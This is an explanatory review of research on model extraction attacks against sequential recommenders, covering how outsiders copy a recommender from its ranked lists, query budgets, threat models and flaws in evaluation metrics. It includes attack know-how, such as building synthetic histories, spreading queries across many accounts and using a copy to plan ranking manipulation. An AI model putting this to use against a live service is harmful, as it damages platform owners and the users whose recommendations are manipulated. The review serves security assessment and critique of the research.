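# Model extraction attacks on sequential recommender systems

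## What a sequential recommender is and what it means to copy one

A sequential recommender is a program that uses the items a person has chosen, in order, to predict their next choice. Shops, film services and game platforms use them to decide what to show customers. In a model extraction attack, an outsider builds a working copy of the program without seeing inside it. The outsider sends it item histories, collects the recommendations it returns, and trains another model to reproduce them. The recommender under attack is the *target* and the outsider's model is the *copy*; many papers call them the "victim" and the "surrogate". *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to sequential recommenders. Nearly all the evidence since then comes from controlled experiments on a few public datasets, so it is better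 evidence of what is possible in a laboratory than of what happens to live services.

### Predicting the next item

Order matters because one choice often leads to another. *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who buys a Nintendo Switch and soon afterwards buys extra controllers, which they would not normally have wanted. A sequential recommender is designed to learn such patterns. It uses only the order of the choices, not how much time passed between them.

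Suppose a viewer has watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, *Aliens* and *Total Recall*, in that order. In the basic form of the task, the recommender receives only the five films' ID numbers, without titles, plots or the viewer's name. It then scores every film in the catalogue on how well it fits as the sixth. *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a function that maps a history [x₁, …, xₜ] to a list of scores [y₁, …, yₘ], one for each of the m items. The k items with the highest scores become the recommendations, called the *top-k list*. With k = 3, this viewer's list might be *Terminator 2*, *RoboCop* and *Predator*.

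Training such a model requires no manual labeling, because each film after the first serves as the label for the films before it. The model is trained to predict *Blade Runner* from *Alien*, then *The Terminator* from those two, and so on. A history of five films therefore gives four training examples.

The service returns the ranking without the scores, because a web page needs only the order to display the items. If the three films above scored 9.1, 9.0 and 4.2, an outsider could not tell that the top two were nearly tied and the third was far behind. Some recommenders turn their scores into probabilities internally, but they don't return those either. According to Yue and colleagues, the interfaces through which other programs query a recommender (APIs) generally return only rankings. In their experiments, the target returned its top 100 items in order.

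### The models that researchers attack

Nearly every study of model extraction uses the same three recommenders as targets. All three represent each item as an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned during training, and score an item by how well its embedding matches a summary of the history. They differ in how they summarize the history.

NARM, Li and colleagues' model, uses a recurrent network, which reads the history one item at a time and updates a running summary after each. An accidental click also changes this summary. Li and colleagues describe a shopper who compares several shirts, clicks on a pair of suit trousers by accident, and goes back to shirts. To limit the effect of such clicks, NARM uses *attention*. It compares its latest summary with the one it held after each earlier click, turns each comparison into a weight, and adds up the earlier summaries using these weights. The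 click on the trousers should then get little weight. The model joins this weighted sum to the final running summary and uses both to score the items.

Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, dropped the recurrent network altogether. Their model, SASRec, is a transformer, a design that came from machine translation and relies on attention throughout. Each position in the history gathers information directly from the other positions, however far back they lie. Attention by itself takes no notice of order, so SASRec adds a learned marker for each position. It also blocks every link from a position to later ones, since otherwise the model could read the answer off the next position during training. The score of item i after t choices is a simple product,

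r(i, t) = Fₜ · Mᵢ,

where Fₜ is the summary of the first t items and Mᵢ is the embedding of item i. These are relevance scores, not probabilities. SASRec is old by the standards of the field but still in use: *When Transformers Meet Recommenders* (2025) combines it with a fine-tuned language model.

BERT4Rec, from Sun and colleagues, is a transformer that uses the items both before and after each position in a user's history. They argued that people's choices do not follow a strict order, so later items can help explain a choice as much as earlier ones. A two-directional model trained to predict the next item would already have access to that item, so BERT4Rec trains by filling in blanks instead. Given five items, it might have to predict the second and fourth from the first, third and fifth. At test time, a blank goes at the end of the history, and the model fills it with its prediction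 of the next item.

Sun and colleagues reported that BERT4Rec beat SASRec on all four of their datasets. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) found that published comparisons of the two give conflicting results, and that BERT4Rec reaches top results only after long enough training. This dispute matters less for extraction, because NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec performed similarly as targets despite their different designs. Yue and colleagues trained all three on film data and ranked each user's true next film against 100 random ones. The true film landed in the top ten for 82.0% of users with NARM, 81.7% with SASRec and 80.6% with BERT4Rec.

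### The datasets

Three public datasets recur as well. These are the counts that Yue and colleagues give:

| Dataset | What it records | Users | Items | Average history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | film ratings | 6,040 | 3,416 | 166 |
| Steam | activity on a video game platform | 334,542 | 13,046 | 13 |
| Amazon Beauty | product reviews | 40,226 | 54,542 | 9 |

Researchers treat every rating or review, however low the rating, as a record that the user chose the item, and they sort each user's records by date. A user's "history" is therefore the order in which they left ratings or reviews, which may not be the order in which they watched or bought things. The dataset counts also depend on how the data are cleaned. Sun and colleagues list 281,428 Steam users, about 53,000 fewer than Yue and colleagues, who say they follow the same procedure.

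MovieLens-1M has far more data per item than Beauty. It has about a million ratings for 3,416 films, or roughly 290 per film, while Beauty has about 350,000 reviews for 54,542 products, or six or seven per product. A recommender trained on Beauty therefore has very little data on most of its catalogue, which makes its behaviour there harder to copy.

### From distillation to extraction

Large networks are slow and expensive to run, so their owners sometimes train a small network on the large one's outputs. This technique, called *distillation*, was later used for extraction. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits the term "knowledge distillation" to Hinton and colleagues, whose paper was *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and traces the idea back to work on "model compression" in 2006. In the classic version, the small network learns from the large one's full set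 of probabilities. If a classifier gives a photo 70% for "wolf" and 28% for "husky", the small network learns more from those probabilities than from the label "wolf" alone.

Model extraction is much the same training process as distillation, but carried out by an outsider. An owner who distils a model has its training data and can inspect its internals. An outsider has neither advantage, and must find inputs to query the target with before training a copy on its outputs. Much of the history of extraction research is about how to obtain those inputs.

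Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the machine learning services of Amazon and BigML, using models that they had trained in their own accounts. For simple models they hardly needed training at all. A logistic regression with d inputs returns the confidence

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

and a little algebra turns each answer into a linear equation in the d weights w and the constant β. So d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for the entire model. One Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with it on every input they tested. They then tried the obvious defence of withholding the confidence values. Their attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. A recommender that returns a bare list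 is in a similar position, although a list of 100 items in order tells an adversary a good deal more than a single label.

Solving equations does not scale to large networks, and later work on images went back to training. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, sent a classifier random images from an unrelated collection and trained a copy on its answers. This worked even when the copy had a different architecture, and they estimated that a reasonable copy of one image-analysis API could cost as little as $30. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses this method as one of its two test attacks.

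Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, used no real images. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce images on which the target and the copy disagreed as much as possible, while training the copy to match the target. Their copies reached between 91% and 99% of the target's accuracy on four datasets. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME), built a similar system with a different measure of disagreement. Their copies reached 99% of the target's accuracy on photos of house numbers and 92% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of everyday objects, using 2 million and 20 million queries respectively. In work on recommenders, DFME instead means the 2021 attack by Yue and colleagues, which *LLM4MEA* (2025) calls SR-DFME and credits as the first to expose recommenders to extraction with synthetic data.

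### Why the image methods do not carry over

Yue and colleagues could not simply reuse these attacks, because a recommender differs from an image classifier at both ends.

A sequential recommender's inputs are discrete. To train their generator, Kariyappa and colleagues change an image very slightly, observe how the target's probabilities change, and infer which direction would increase the disagreement between the target and the copy. Film numbers don't allow such small changes, because there is no film between number 1,204 and number 1,205, and those two films may have nothing in common.

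Each platform also has its own catalogue, so an attacker can't query a recommender with another platform's data. Image classifiers can be queried this way, though the copy's accuracy depends on the data. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy, while house numbers gave 66.6% at best and handwritten digits 37.2%. Even the digits were images that the target could process. A purchase history from another shop consists of ID numbers that are missing from the target's catalogue or, worse, belong to different products there.

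The remaining obstacle is the output, because both image attacks train the copy to match the target's probabilities or quantities calculated from them, and a top-k list contains neither. Yue and colleagues had to train on the order of the items alone. To replace the missing data, they built made-up histories, taking each next item from the target's own recommendations.

### Copying behaviour, not weights

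In their experiments, Yue and colleagues compare what the target and the copy recommend. They never compare the two models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces, although they open by asking whether extraction can "steal" them.

The reason is that for many networks nobody can recover the exact weights from inputs and outputs, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. In a network of the common ReLU type, doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving all those that lead out doesn't change what the network does, and neither does shuffling the neurons within a layer. An outsider can therefore at best recover one of many networks that behave identically. A ranked list reveals even less, since doubling every score leaves the order unchanged.

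The 2021 experiments show that copying a model has little to do with matching its weights. Some copies had a different architecture from the target, such as a NARM copy of a SASRec target, so there were no matching sets of weights to compare. NARM worked best as the copy, and on average about six of its top ten items were also in the target's top ten. *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the result more cautiously than the original paper, saying the 2021 copies have "a certain degree of functional similarity" to the target.

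### Why an owner would care

The most obvious worry is lost investment. A good recommender depends on years of customer behaviour, which outsiders cannot easily collect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* that most platforms keep user histories private, so someone who reads a customer's review on Amazon cannot tell what else that customer bought. With a copy, a rival gets some of the benefit of that data without having to collect it. But the copy can only recommend items from the target's catalogue, so it is most useful to a business that sells much the same things, as many film services and game shops do.

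Owners may also worry that a copy reveals information about their users. Tramèr and colleagues showed that for one kind of classifier, the extracted model reveals significant information about individual training examples. Many techniques for determining whether a person's record was in the training data also work better when the attacker can inspect the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues list private information among what a recommender may contain. For recommenders, however, such leakage is more a plausible concern than a finding. Yue and colleagues mention it as a general danger of extraction, but their experiments test manipulation instead.

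A copy is most obviously useful to an attacker who wants to manipulate the target's recommendations. The target shows only a list, but with a copy the attacker can see every score and how each would respond to a change in the history. Someone who wants to push a product up the rankings can test methods privately on the copy, as many times as they like, before trying one on the target.

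## Setting out what the adversary can see, ask and spend

An attack that works for someone with a tenth of a shop's customer records may fail for someone with none. Before reading any results, an assessor therefore has to decide what real data the adversary holds, what they can see of the catalogue, whether they know the target's architecture, how many queries they can make, and how long a list the target returns. Security researchers call these assumptions a *threat model*.

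Five attacks show how much these assumptions vary. The first is DFME (Yue and colleagues, 2021). *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* adds a small sample of real histories, and *LLM4MEA* uses a language model to choose the items in each made-up history. *Sim4Rec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to generate histories for which the target and the copy produce different outputs. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps DFME's way of making histories but gives the most weight to the top of each list when training the copy.

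| Attack | Real data | Item information | List length | Target's architecture | Main budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, Yue and colleagues | None | ID numbers | 100 | Known, then relaxed | 5,000 sequences |
| *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks* | 10% or less | ID numbers and metadata | 100 | Same as the copy's, then relaxed | 5,000 sequences |
| *LLM4MEA* | None; a few short histories in a second test | Titles and categories | 100 | Known, then relaxed | 5,000 sequences |
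| Sim4Rec, Wang and colleagues | None | ID numbers | 100 | Unknown | 1,000 queries, unit undefined |
| Position-weighted, Zhang, Li and colleagues | None for the copy | ID numbers | Not given | Not stated | Not given |

### What the adversary knows

Yue and colleagues set the strictest limit on data, giving their adversary no histories and no knowledge of which items are popular. They note that drawing items by popularity would also have made the fake data resemble the real data, but it would have broken this restriction. The restriction is too strict for many real shops, where anyone can read best-seller lists and review counts. A "data-free" result may therefore understate the risk to the owner.

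The few-shot adversary holds up to 10% of the training data, which for MovieLens would be about 100,000 ratings. The adversary uses this sample only as a guide for writing made-up histories and never trains the copy on it directly. The paper doesn't cover how the adversary got the sample, though it mentions social engineering and unauthorised access to databases. That makes the scenario a little odd, because someone who has broken into the database could probably take more than a tenth of it.

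A competitor is a more plausible adversary. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives the adversary a second dataset, which the target never trained on, from similar customers choosing among the same items. The adversary also has 10% of the target's data and can request recommendations for the users in that sample. The method suits recommenders that store a fixed profile for each user, so the adversary queries existing users and doesn't have to invent histories. The results provide little evidence about sequential targets, but a rival with its own customer records is worth considering for them too.

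In *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, however, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that an adversary can get the target's training records or a substitute for them. Zhang and Chen add that crawling a platform for histories is extremely slow and gives data of uncertain quality. The owner of a particular service can judge whether an adversary could get such data by checking whether user profiles are public, whether the company has ever released a dataset, and whether a competitor sells the same things.

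All of these attacks need a list of valid items, because even a history built from the target's own recommendations needs a first item. For a shop or film service, that list is usually public. LLM4MEA also needs titles and categories, because a language model can infer little from an ID such as "item 1,204", but these are normally on the same page.

Two of the papers seem to use more than their threat models allow. The few-shot paper says that its adversary sees only ranked lists, but its method for choosing the next item uses "embeddings of candidate items from the black-box recommendation model". This may mean only that the candidates come from the target's list. If the embeddings themselves come from the target, the adversary has internal information that a ranked list would not reveal. The 2026 paper has a clearer mismatch. Its adversary copies the target without any training data, but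 to manipulate the target it uses "historical logs" to work out which items people tend to choose together. An assessor can count the copying results as data-free, but not the manipulation results.

The copy's architecture matters most when the attack is weak. Wang and colleagues ran Sim4Rec and DFME against a SASRec target trained on Steam, with 1,000 queries each, and measured the share of the target's top ten items that also appeared in the copy's top ten. With Sim4Rec, the share was 64.5% when the copy was also a SASRec and 57.9% when it was a NARM. With DFME, the same change of architecture reduced the share from 50.2% to 18.7%.

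Keeping the architecture confidential, which LLM4MEA recommends on the basis of similar comparisons, probably protects owners less than one might expect. DFME collects all its lists before training, so an adversary who doesn't know the architecture can train several kinds of copy on the same lists and keep the one that predicts the target best. This takes more computing time but no more queries. Sim4Rec is different because it chooses its queries based on the copy it is training.

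### What a budget of 5,000 means

Five thousand queries sounds modest for a service with millions of visitors. But Yue and colleagues count a whole sequence as one unit of budget, while recording a top-100 list after every item in it. To build a history of 200 films, the adversary submits one film, picks a second from the list that comes back, submits those two, and so on. The number of lists is therefore

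lists = sequences × items per sequence.

Their sequences contain up to 200 items for MovieLens and up to 50 for Steam and Beauty. In the table below, the interaction count for MovieLens comes from Wang and colleagues, and the counts for Steam and Beauty come from *LLM4MEA*.

| Dataset | Lists from 5,000 sequences | Interactions in the dataset | Lists per 100 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | up to 1,000,000 | about 1.0 million | 100 |
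| Steam | up to 250,000 | 4,212,380 | 6 |
| Beauty | up to 250,000 | 353,962 | 71 |

On MovieLens, the "limited" budget covers 5,000 synthetic viewers, compared with 6,040 real ones in the dataset, and yields about one list for every rating in the dataset. Each list ranks 100 films, while a rating records one choice, so the adversary has more to learn from than the target's owner had, at least by volume.

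The Steam result is more worrying because the copies shared 67% to 72% of the target's top ten, even though the adversary got only six lists per 100 interactions. On MovieLens, the adversary got four times as many lists, and the copies shared 59% to 75%. One likely reason is that Steam has about 320 interactions per game, slightly more than MovieLens has per film.

This arithmetic also explains why Yue and colleagues describe their queries as limited, while Zhu and colleagues call the same attack's queries "abundant" and the assumption unreasonable. If we count lists, Zhu and colleagues have the better case, certainly for MovieLens.

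Later papers have the same problem or a worse one. The few-shot paper counts one submitted sequence as one query and describes the target returning one list, but its training formula compares the target and the copy after every item. Sim4Rec has a budget of 1,000 queries but never defines a query. If a query is a sequence of the usual length, the budget allows up to 200,000 lists for MovieLens and 50,000 for each of the other two datasets. Sim4Rec also draws one set of histories from the target's lists to prepare its generator, then submits the generator's histories during training. It is unclear whether the first set counts towards the 1,000 queries, so Sim4Rec and DFME may not have had equal numbers of queries when compared at "the same budget".

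The 2026 paper doesn't state a query budget. Its DFME results for NARM and SASRec on MovieLens and Steam match those of Yue and colleagues to the third decimal place. This suggests Zhang, Li and colleagues took the results from the 2021 paper, but the match doesn't show how many queries their own method used.

LLM4MEA's language model can optionally pick five items from each list instead of one, which cuts the number of lists needed to build a history to about a fifth. An adversary who wants to train on the list after every item would still have to request the remaining lists.

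An assessor should convert every budget into lists before comparing it with a service's traffic, because server logs record requests and each request returns one list. At one request every ten seconds, a single account would need about 116 days of continuous requests to collect a million lists, and about 29 days to collect 250,000. If 5,000 accounts split the million equally, each would make only 200 requests.

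### What more queries buy

Yue and colleagues found that the copy improves quickly at first as the budget grows, but only marginally beyond a certain point. They add that an adversary may need only a copy close enough to plan an attack with.

Because Wang and colleagues later ran DFME with 1,000 queries, their results can be set beside the original ones at 5,000. These are the shares of the target's top ten that the copy reproduced, with the same architecture on both sides:

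| Dataset | NARM, 1,000 | NARM, 5,000 | SASRec, 1,000 | SASRec, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 68.9% | 74.7% | 50.2% | 66.2% |
| Steam | 61.1% | 72.2% | 50.2% | 70.2% |
| Beauty | 36.4% | 42.5% | 12.5% | 35.7% |

Five times the budget added 6 to 11 percentage points for NARM and 16 to 23 for SASRec. NARM therefore has most of its final overlap by 1,000 sequences, while SASRec gains more of its overlap later. This comparison is rough because each team trained its own targets. When the LLM4MEA paper repeated DFME on SASRec and Beauty with 5,000 sequences, it reported 59.7% where Yue and colleagues had 35.7%, a difference about as large as SASRec's gain from the larger budget.

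The few-shot paper reports the opposite pattern. NARM responded to the budget more than SASRec or BERT4Rec did, with a marked jump between 4,000 and 5,000 sequences. The paper suggests that the last thousand made-up histories may have been closer to the real data. But nothing in the method as described would make later histories better than earlier ones, so chance seems at least as good an explanation. A single jump in one model is weak evidence that copies keep improving sharply at 5,000 sequences.

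Wang and colleagues varied the budget on Beauty from 500 to 5,000 queries. Overlap rose with the budget for every method, though sometimes only slightly. When Sim4Rec used a SASRec to copy a NARM, overlap was 36.9% with 1,000 queries and 37.4% with 2,000. DFME needed 5,000 queries to reach about the same overlap. When a NARM copied a SASRec with 500 queries, Sim4Rec reached 10.9% and the other methods were close to zero.

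These numbers are discouraging for an owner considering request limits. Stopping the adversary at 1,000 sequences instead of 5,000 would substantially worsen a SASRec copy on Beauty, but a NARM copy on MovieLens would still share about seven of the target's top ten films.

### How live services differ

In all five papers, the target is a single trained model that accepts any history and returns a ranked list. Returning only a ranked list is realistic, as *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) also notes, but most of the rest of the setup is simpler than a commercial service. The differences below are reasons to expect a worse copy when the target is a commercial service, but none of the five papers measures how much worse.

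Visitors to a website usually have to build a history by opening an account and clicking on one item at a time, rather than typing it in. LLM4MEA describes its adversary's access in this way. Histories built from the target's own lists are easier to enter like this because the next item is already on the screen, while for random histories the adversary would have to look up every item. Each new sequence also needs a fresh account or a cleared history, so an adversary with a budget of 5,000 sequences would have to appear as roughly 5,000 new users.

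Yue and colleagues argue that such histories resemble real behaviour and are hard to detect, but they did not test them against a detector. A detector could catch some by their length, since the made-up Beauty histories run to 50 items and the average real one has nine. Zhang and Chen are pessimistic about detection in general because real people behave so irregularly that it is hard to define an abnormal sequence.

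Large services also tend to recommend in stages. One model narrows the catalogue to hundreds of candidates, another ranks them, and business rules then remove out-of-stock items or insert advertisements. An adversary who trains on the final list copies the combined effect of these stages. For example, a sponsored shampoo at the top of the list would look like the model's own choice. This might not matter to a rival who only wants similar recommendations, but it would make the underlying sequential model harder to probe accurately.

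The list may also depend on the time of day, the device or the visitor's location, so two accounts with identical histories can get different recommendations. This doesn't happen in the experiments, because the history is the model's only input. On a live service, the adversary would have to treat those differences as noise or train the copy to match the target for only one kind of visitor at one time.

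The target models in the experiments stay fixed while the adversary collects lists, but a real service may retrain its model during that time. If it retrains every night and the collection takes a month, the lists come from about thirty slightly different models, and the finished copy starts going out of date at once. The adversary's own clicks may also enter the new training data. The effect of retraining depends on how fast tastes and stock change, so it is presumably larger for news than for old films.

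Few web pages show 100 recommendations at once. The few-shot attack still worked with lists of 50, but LLM4MEA's copies improved as the list grew from 10 items to 200, so an attacker learns less from a service that shows ten than from the longer lists used in these experiments.

### What people have done on live services

The best evidence on collecting recommendations at scale comes from audits, in which researchers run automated accounts ("sock puppets") to see what a platform shows different kinds of user. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 experiments with accounts that first watched Democratic or Republican videos. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reports that the accounts viewed about 394,000 videos in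 total. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, used about 200 accounts, which were shown 217,064 different videos.

The larger audit took more steps than DFME, which collects 250,000 lists for Steam or Beauty, but it yielded far less information. Each step on TikTok reveals one recommended video, while each step in the experiments reveals 100 ranked items, or 25 million positions in total. The audit also took more than six months, from 30 April to 11 November 2024, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. The work was also difficult. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team recalls learning from an earlier YouTube audit "how many things can go wrong", and then discovering new ones.

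Another audit collected data in a way similar to LLM4MEA. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each bot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, to judge from a video's description and hashtags whether it matched the bot's assigned interests. So a language model can steer an account through a real feed. But these audits were designed to measure what TikTok promotes, not to train a copy of its recommender.

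In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) gathered recommendations from several public websites by acting as ordinary users, and trained a model to estimate which items each site treats as similar. They report that its estimates correlated highly with those of the original recommenders. For ethical reasons, they tested their manipulation attacks only on datasets. Their model learns which items go together but not how a sequence of choices changes the next recommendation, so it is simpler than a copy of SASRec. Still, their results show that lists from a live site can be good enough to learn from.

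No one appears to have published an extraction of a live sequential recommender. No study from 2026 appears to cover extraction against generative recommenders either, a newer kind that generates the next item's identifier piece by piece instead of scoring the whole catalogue. An assessor whose service uses a generative recommender has only the results for NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec to go on, and we don't know how well they carry over.

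## Measuring how close a copy is to the original

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copy's *accuracy* from its *fidelity*. A copied recommender is accurate if people go on to choose the items it ranks highest, and faithful if it ranks the same items highest as the target does. Jagielski and colleagues point out that these goals conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. If the target keeps recommending horror films to someone who hates them, a faithful copy should do the same, even though this makes it less accurate.

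Whether an adversary needs accuracy or fidelity depends on their goal. A rival who wants to recommend films to its own customers needs accuracy, and would benefit if the copy outperformed the target. Someone who wants to push a product up the target's rankings needs fidelity, because a trick that works on the copy is useful only if the target responds the same way.

### Three measures on one pair of lists

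Suppose the viewer with the five science fiction films chose *Predator* as their sixth. Researchers hide that last choice, give the first five films to both the target and the copy, and look at the two lists that come back:

| Rank | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Terminator 2* | *RoboCop* |
| 2 | *RoboCop* | *Terminator 2* |
| 3 | *Predator* | *Escape from New York* |
| 4 | *The Thing* | *Predator* |
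| 5 | *The Abyss* | *Dune* |

*Recall@K* is 1 if the hidden film appears in the top K and 0 otherwise, so Recall@5 is 1 for both models. Its average over many users is the share whose next choice was in the top K. Some papers call it the hit rate. The two are equal when each user has only one hidden item, as *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* notes.

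*NDCG@K* (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also gives credit for a high position. For one hidden item at rank r,

NDCG@K = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r ≤ K, and 0 otherwise.

The target ranks *Predator* third and scores 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.50, while the copy ranks it fourth and scores 1 / log₂ 5 = 0.43.

*Agreement@K*, which Yue and colleagues defined for their 2021 attack, compares the two lists with each other:

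Agreement@K = (number of items in both top-K lists) / K.

The lists have three films in common, so Agreement@5 is 3/5, or 60%. The hidden film doesn't affect Agreement. If the viewer had chosen *The Thing* instead, the copy's Recall would have dropped to 0 while the target's stayed at 1, and Agreement would still be 60%.

### Copies that recommend well but differently

In 2021, Yue and colleagues used random film sequences to copy a NARM recommender trained on MovieLens. The copy's Recall@10 was 80.9%, almost the same as the target's 82.0%. But its Agreement@10 was only 60.5%, so on average about four of its top ten films differed from the target's. In *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, a copy of BERT4Rec had a higher Recall@10 than its target (75.4% compared with 72.2%), although the two shared only half of their top ten items.

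A copy can match the target's Recall while recommending different films, because Recall only checks whether each list contains one particular film. An assessor therefore can't tell from Recall alone whether the copy has learned the target's own recommendation patterns or just what viewers generally like.

The opposite also happens, which is more puzzling. *LLM4MEA* copied a BERT4Rec trained on Amazon Beauty, again with random sequences, and reported an Agreement@10 of 70.1%. Yet the copy's Recall@10 was 29.1%, against 49.4% for the target. The copy shared about seven of the target's top ten products but lost two-fifths of its hits, probably because of how these papers calculate Recall.

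### Ranking against 100 random items

To save time, most extraction studies rank the hidden item against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. This is called *sampled evaluation*, and it makes the task much easier. A model that ranked the 101 items at random would have a Recall@10 of 10/101, or 9.9%. Over the full MovieLens catalogue of 3,416 films, random ranking would give 0.3%.

Sampled evaluation also raises the scores of real models. Yue and colleagues reported a sampled Recall@10 of 80.6% for BERT4Rec on MovieLens, while *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* reported 20.3% over the full catalogue. Different teams trained the two models, so training may explain some of the difference. However, the watermarking paper also reports sampled figures for its own target models, and the gap is nearly as wide. BERT4Rec scored 72.2% with sampling and 20.3% over the full catalogue,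 while SASRec scored 82.3% and 27.2%.

For example, a film that the model ranks 300th out of 3,416 has about 9% of the catalogue above it, so about nine of the 100 random films will also rank above it. It then finishes around tenth and counts as a hit more often than not, though few viewers would scroll that far down the full list. Sampled Recall@10 is therefore close to the share of users whose next item is in the top tenth of the catalogue, which is about 340 films on MovieLens, 1,300 games on Steam and 5,450 products on Beauty.

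The BERT4Rec copy probably had high Agreement@10 but low sampled Recall@10 because the adversary saw only the top 100 products for each history. The copy could learn the top of the ranking and still get the next few thousand products wrong. Agreement@10 measures only the top, while sampled Recall@10 depends heavily on the products ranked below it. A copy trained on real Beauty histories had almost the same results (70.5% Agreement@10 and 28.9% sampled Recall@10), so the made-up histories did not cause the mismatch.

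Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that sampling can also change which recommender looks best. They imagined three recommenders, a catalogue of 10,000 items and five users:

| Recommender | Rank of each user's true item | Recall@10, whole catalogue | Recall@10, against 99 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0% | 40% |
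| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 20% | 57% |

Recommender A never ranks the right item in the top ten, but testing against a random sample of items gives it a perfect score. Repeating the test with new random items doesn't remove the error, because it is a bias and doesn't average out. The same problem occurred with real algorithms on MovieLens data, where sampling made the worst recommender look like the best.

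Krichene and Rendle also offer a correction. If an item finishes at rank r̃ against m random items from a catalogue of n, they estimate its true rank as

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1) / m.

When a MovieLens film is ranked against 100 random films and finishes second, its estimated rank among all films is 35. Only a film that ranks above all 100 can count towards the corrected Recall@10, so a sample of this size provides very little information about the top ten. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) found that even the best estimates from basic sampling were inaccurate for small K. Krichene and Rendle mainly advise avoiding sampling wherever possible.

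Their study mostly covered older, non-sequential recommenders. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation* (2021) found the same inconsistencies in neural sequential models, and choosing the random items by popularity did not fix them. It concluded that sampled comparisons are likely to fail regardless of sample size. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) did find that larger samples brought the order of algorithms closer to the order from ranking every item, but it advised against sampling on small datasets. MovieLens is small enough for researchers to rank every item.

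The practice has survived, partly because researchers want to compare their results with older ones. *Cross-Domain Sequential Recommendation with Representation-Level User Transfer* (2026) gives this reason for using 999 random items on Amazon data, though it ranks the whole catalogue on industrial data. Among extraction studies, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ranked every item to avoid sampling bias, but they did not report Agreement.

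Yue and colleagues report that their copies kept about 94.5% of the target's Recall@10 on average. This shows that the copies place the next item in the top tenth of the catalogue almost as often as the target does. It doesn't show how often they place it among the ten items a visitor would see, and the percentage kept on that measure could be higher or lower.

Agreement seems to avoid this problem. Yue and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether they calculated it on the same 101 items, but their results suggest that they used full lists. Two random rankings of 101 items would share 9.9% of their top tens on average, yet one copy in the 2021 experiments had an Agreement@10 of just 4.3%. That copy's sampled Recall@10 was 35.2%, well above chance, so its agreement with the target would probably not have fallen below the random level if it had been measured on those 101 items.

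### What counts as high Agreement

Two random top-ten lists from a catalogue of n items share 10/n of their items on average, which is 0.3% for MovieLens, 0.08% for Steam and 0.02% for Beauty. Every copy in these studies scores well above this chance level. A tougher baseline would be recommending the ten most popular items to every user, since recommenders tend to favour popular items. Neither Yue and colleagues nor the *LLM4MEA* paper reports how much such a list would overlap with the target's recommendations.

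For a comparison at the high end, the *LLM4MEA* researchers trained copies on a limited subset of the target's real training data, in rows labelled "Secret". These are the copies' Agreement@10 figures:

| Model | Beauty | Games | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 60.5% | 62.6% | 76.6% |
| SASRec | 75.3% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| BERT4Rec | 70.5% | 63.5% | 77.4% |

With NARM, LLM4MEA's copies made without any real data scored about 2 to 5 percentage points higher than the "Secret" copies on all three datasets. One possible reason is that made-up Beauty histories can be much longer than real ones, so the same number of them can yield more lists to learn from. The paper also doesn't explain whether the "Secret" copies learned from the target's lists or from the users' real next choices. The "Secret" figures are a useful comparison for that paper's attacks, but they don't show how close a copy could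 get.

### The missing control

None of the extraction studies appears to report how closely the target's recommendations match those of the same model retrained on the same data with a different random seed. Some recommendations would change, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. An Agreement of 70% between the copy and the target would look poor if the target and its retrained version shared 95% of their top ten, and excellent if they shared 65%.

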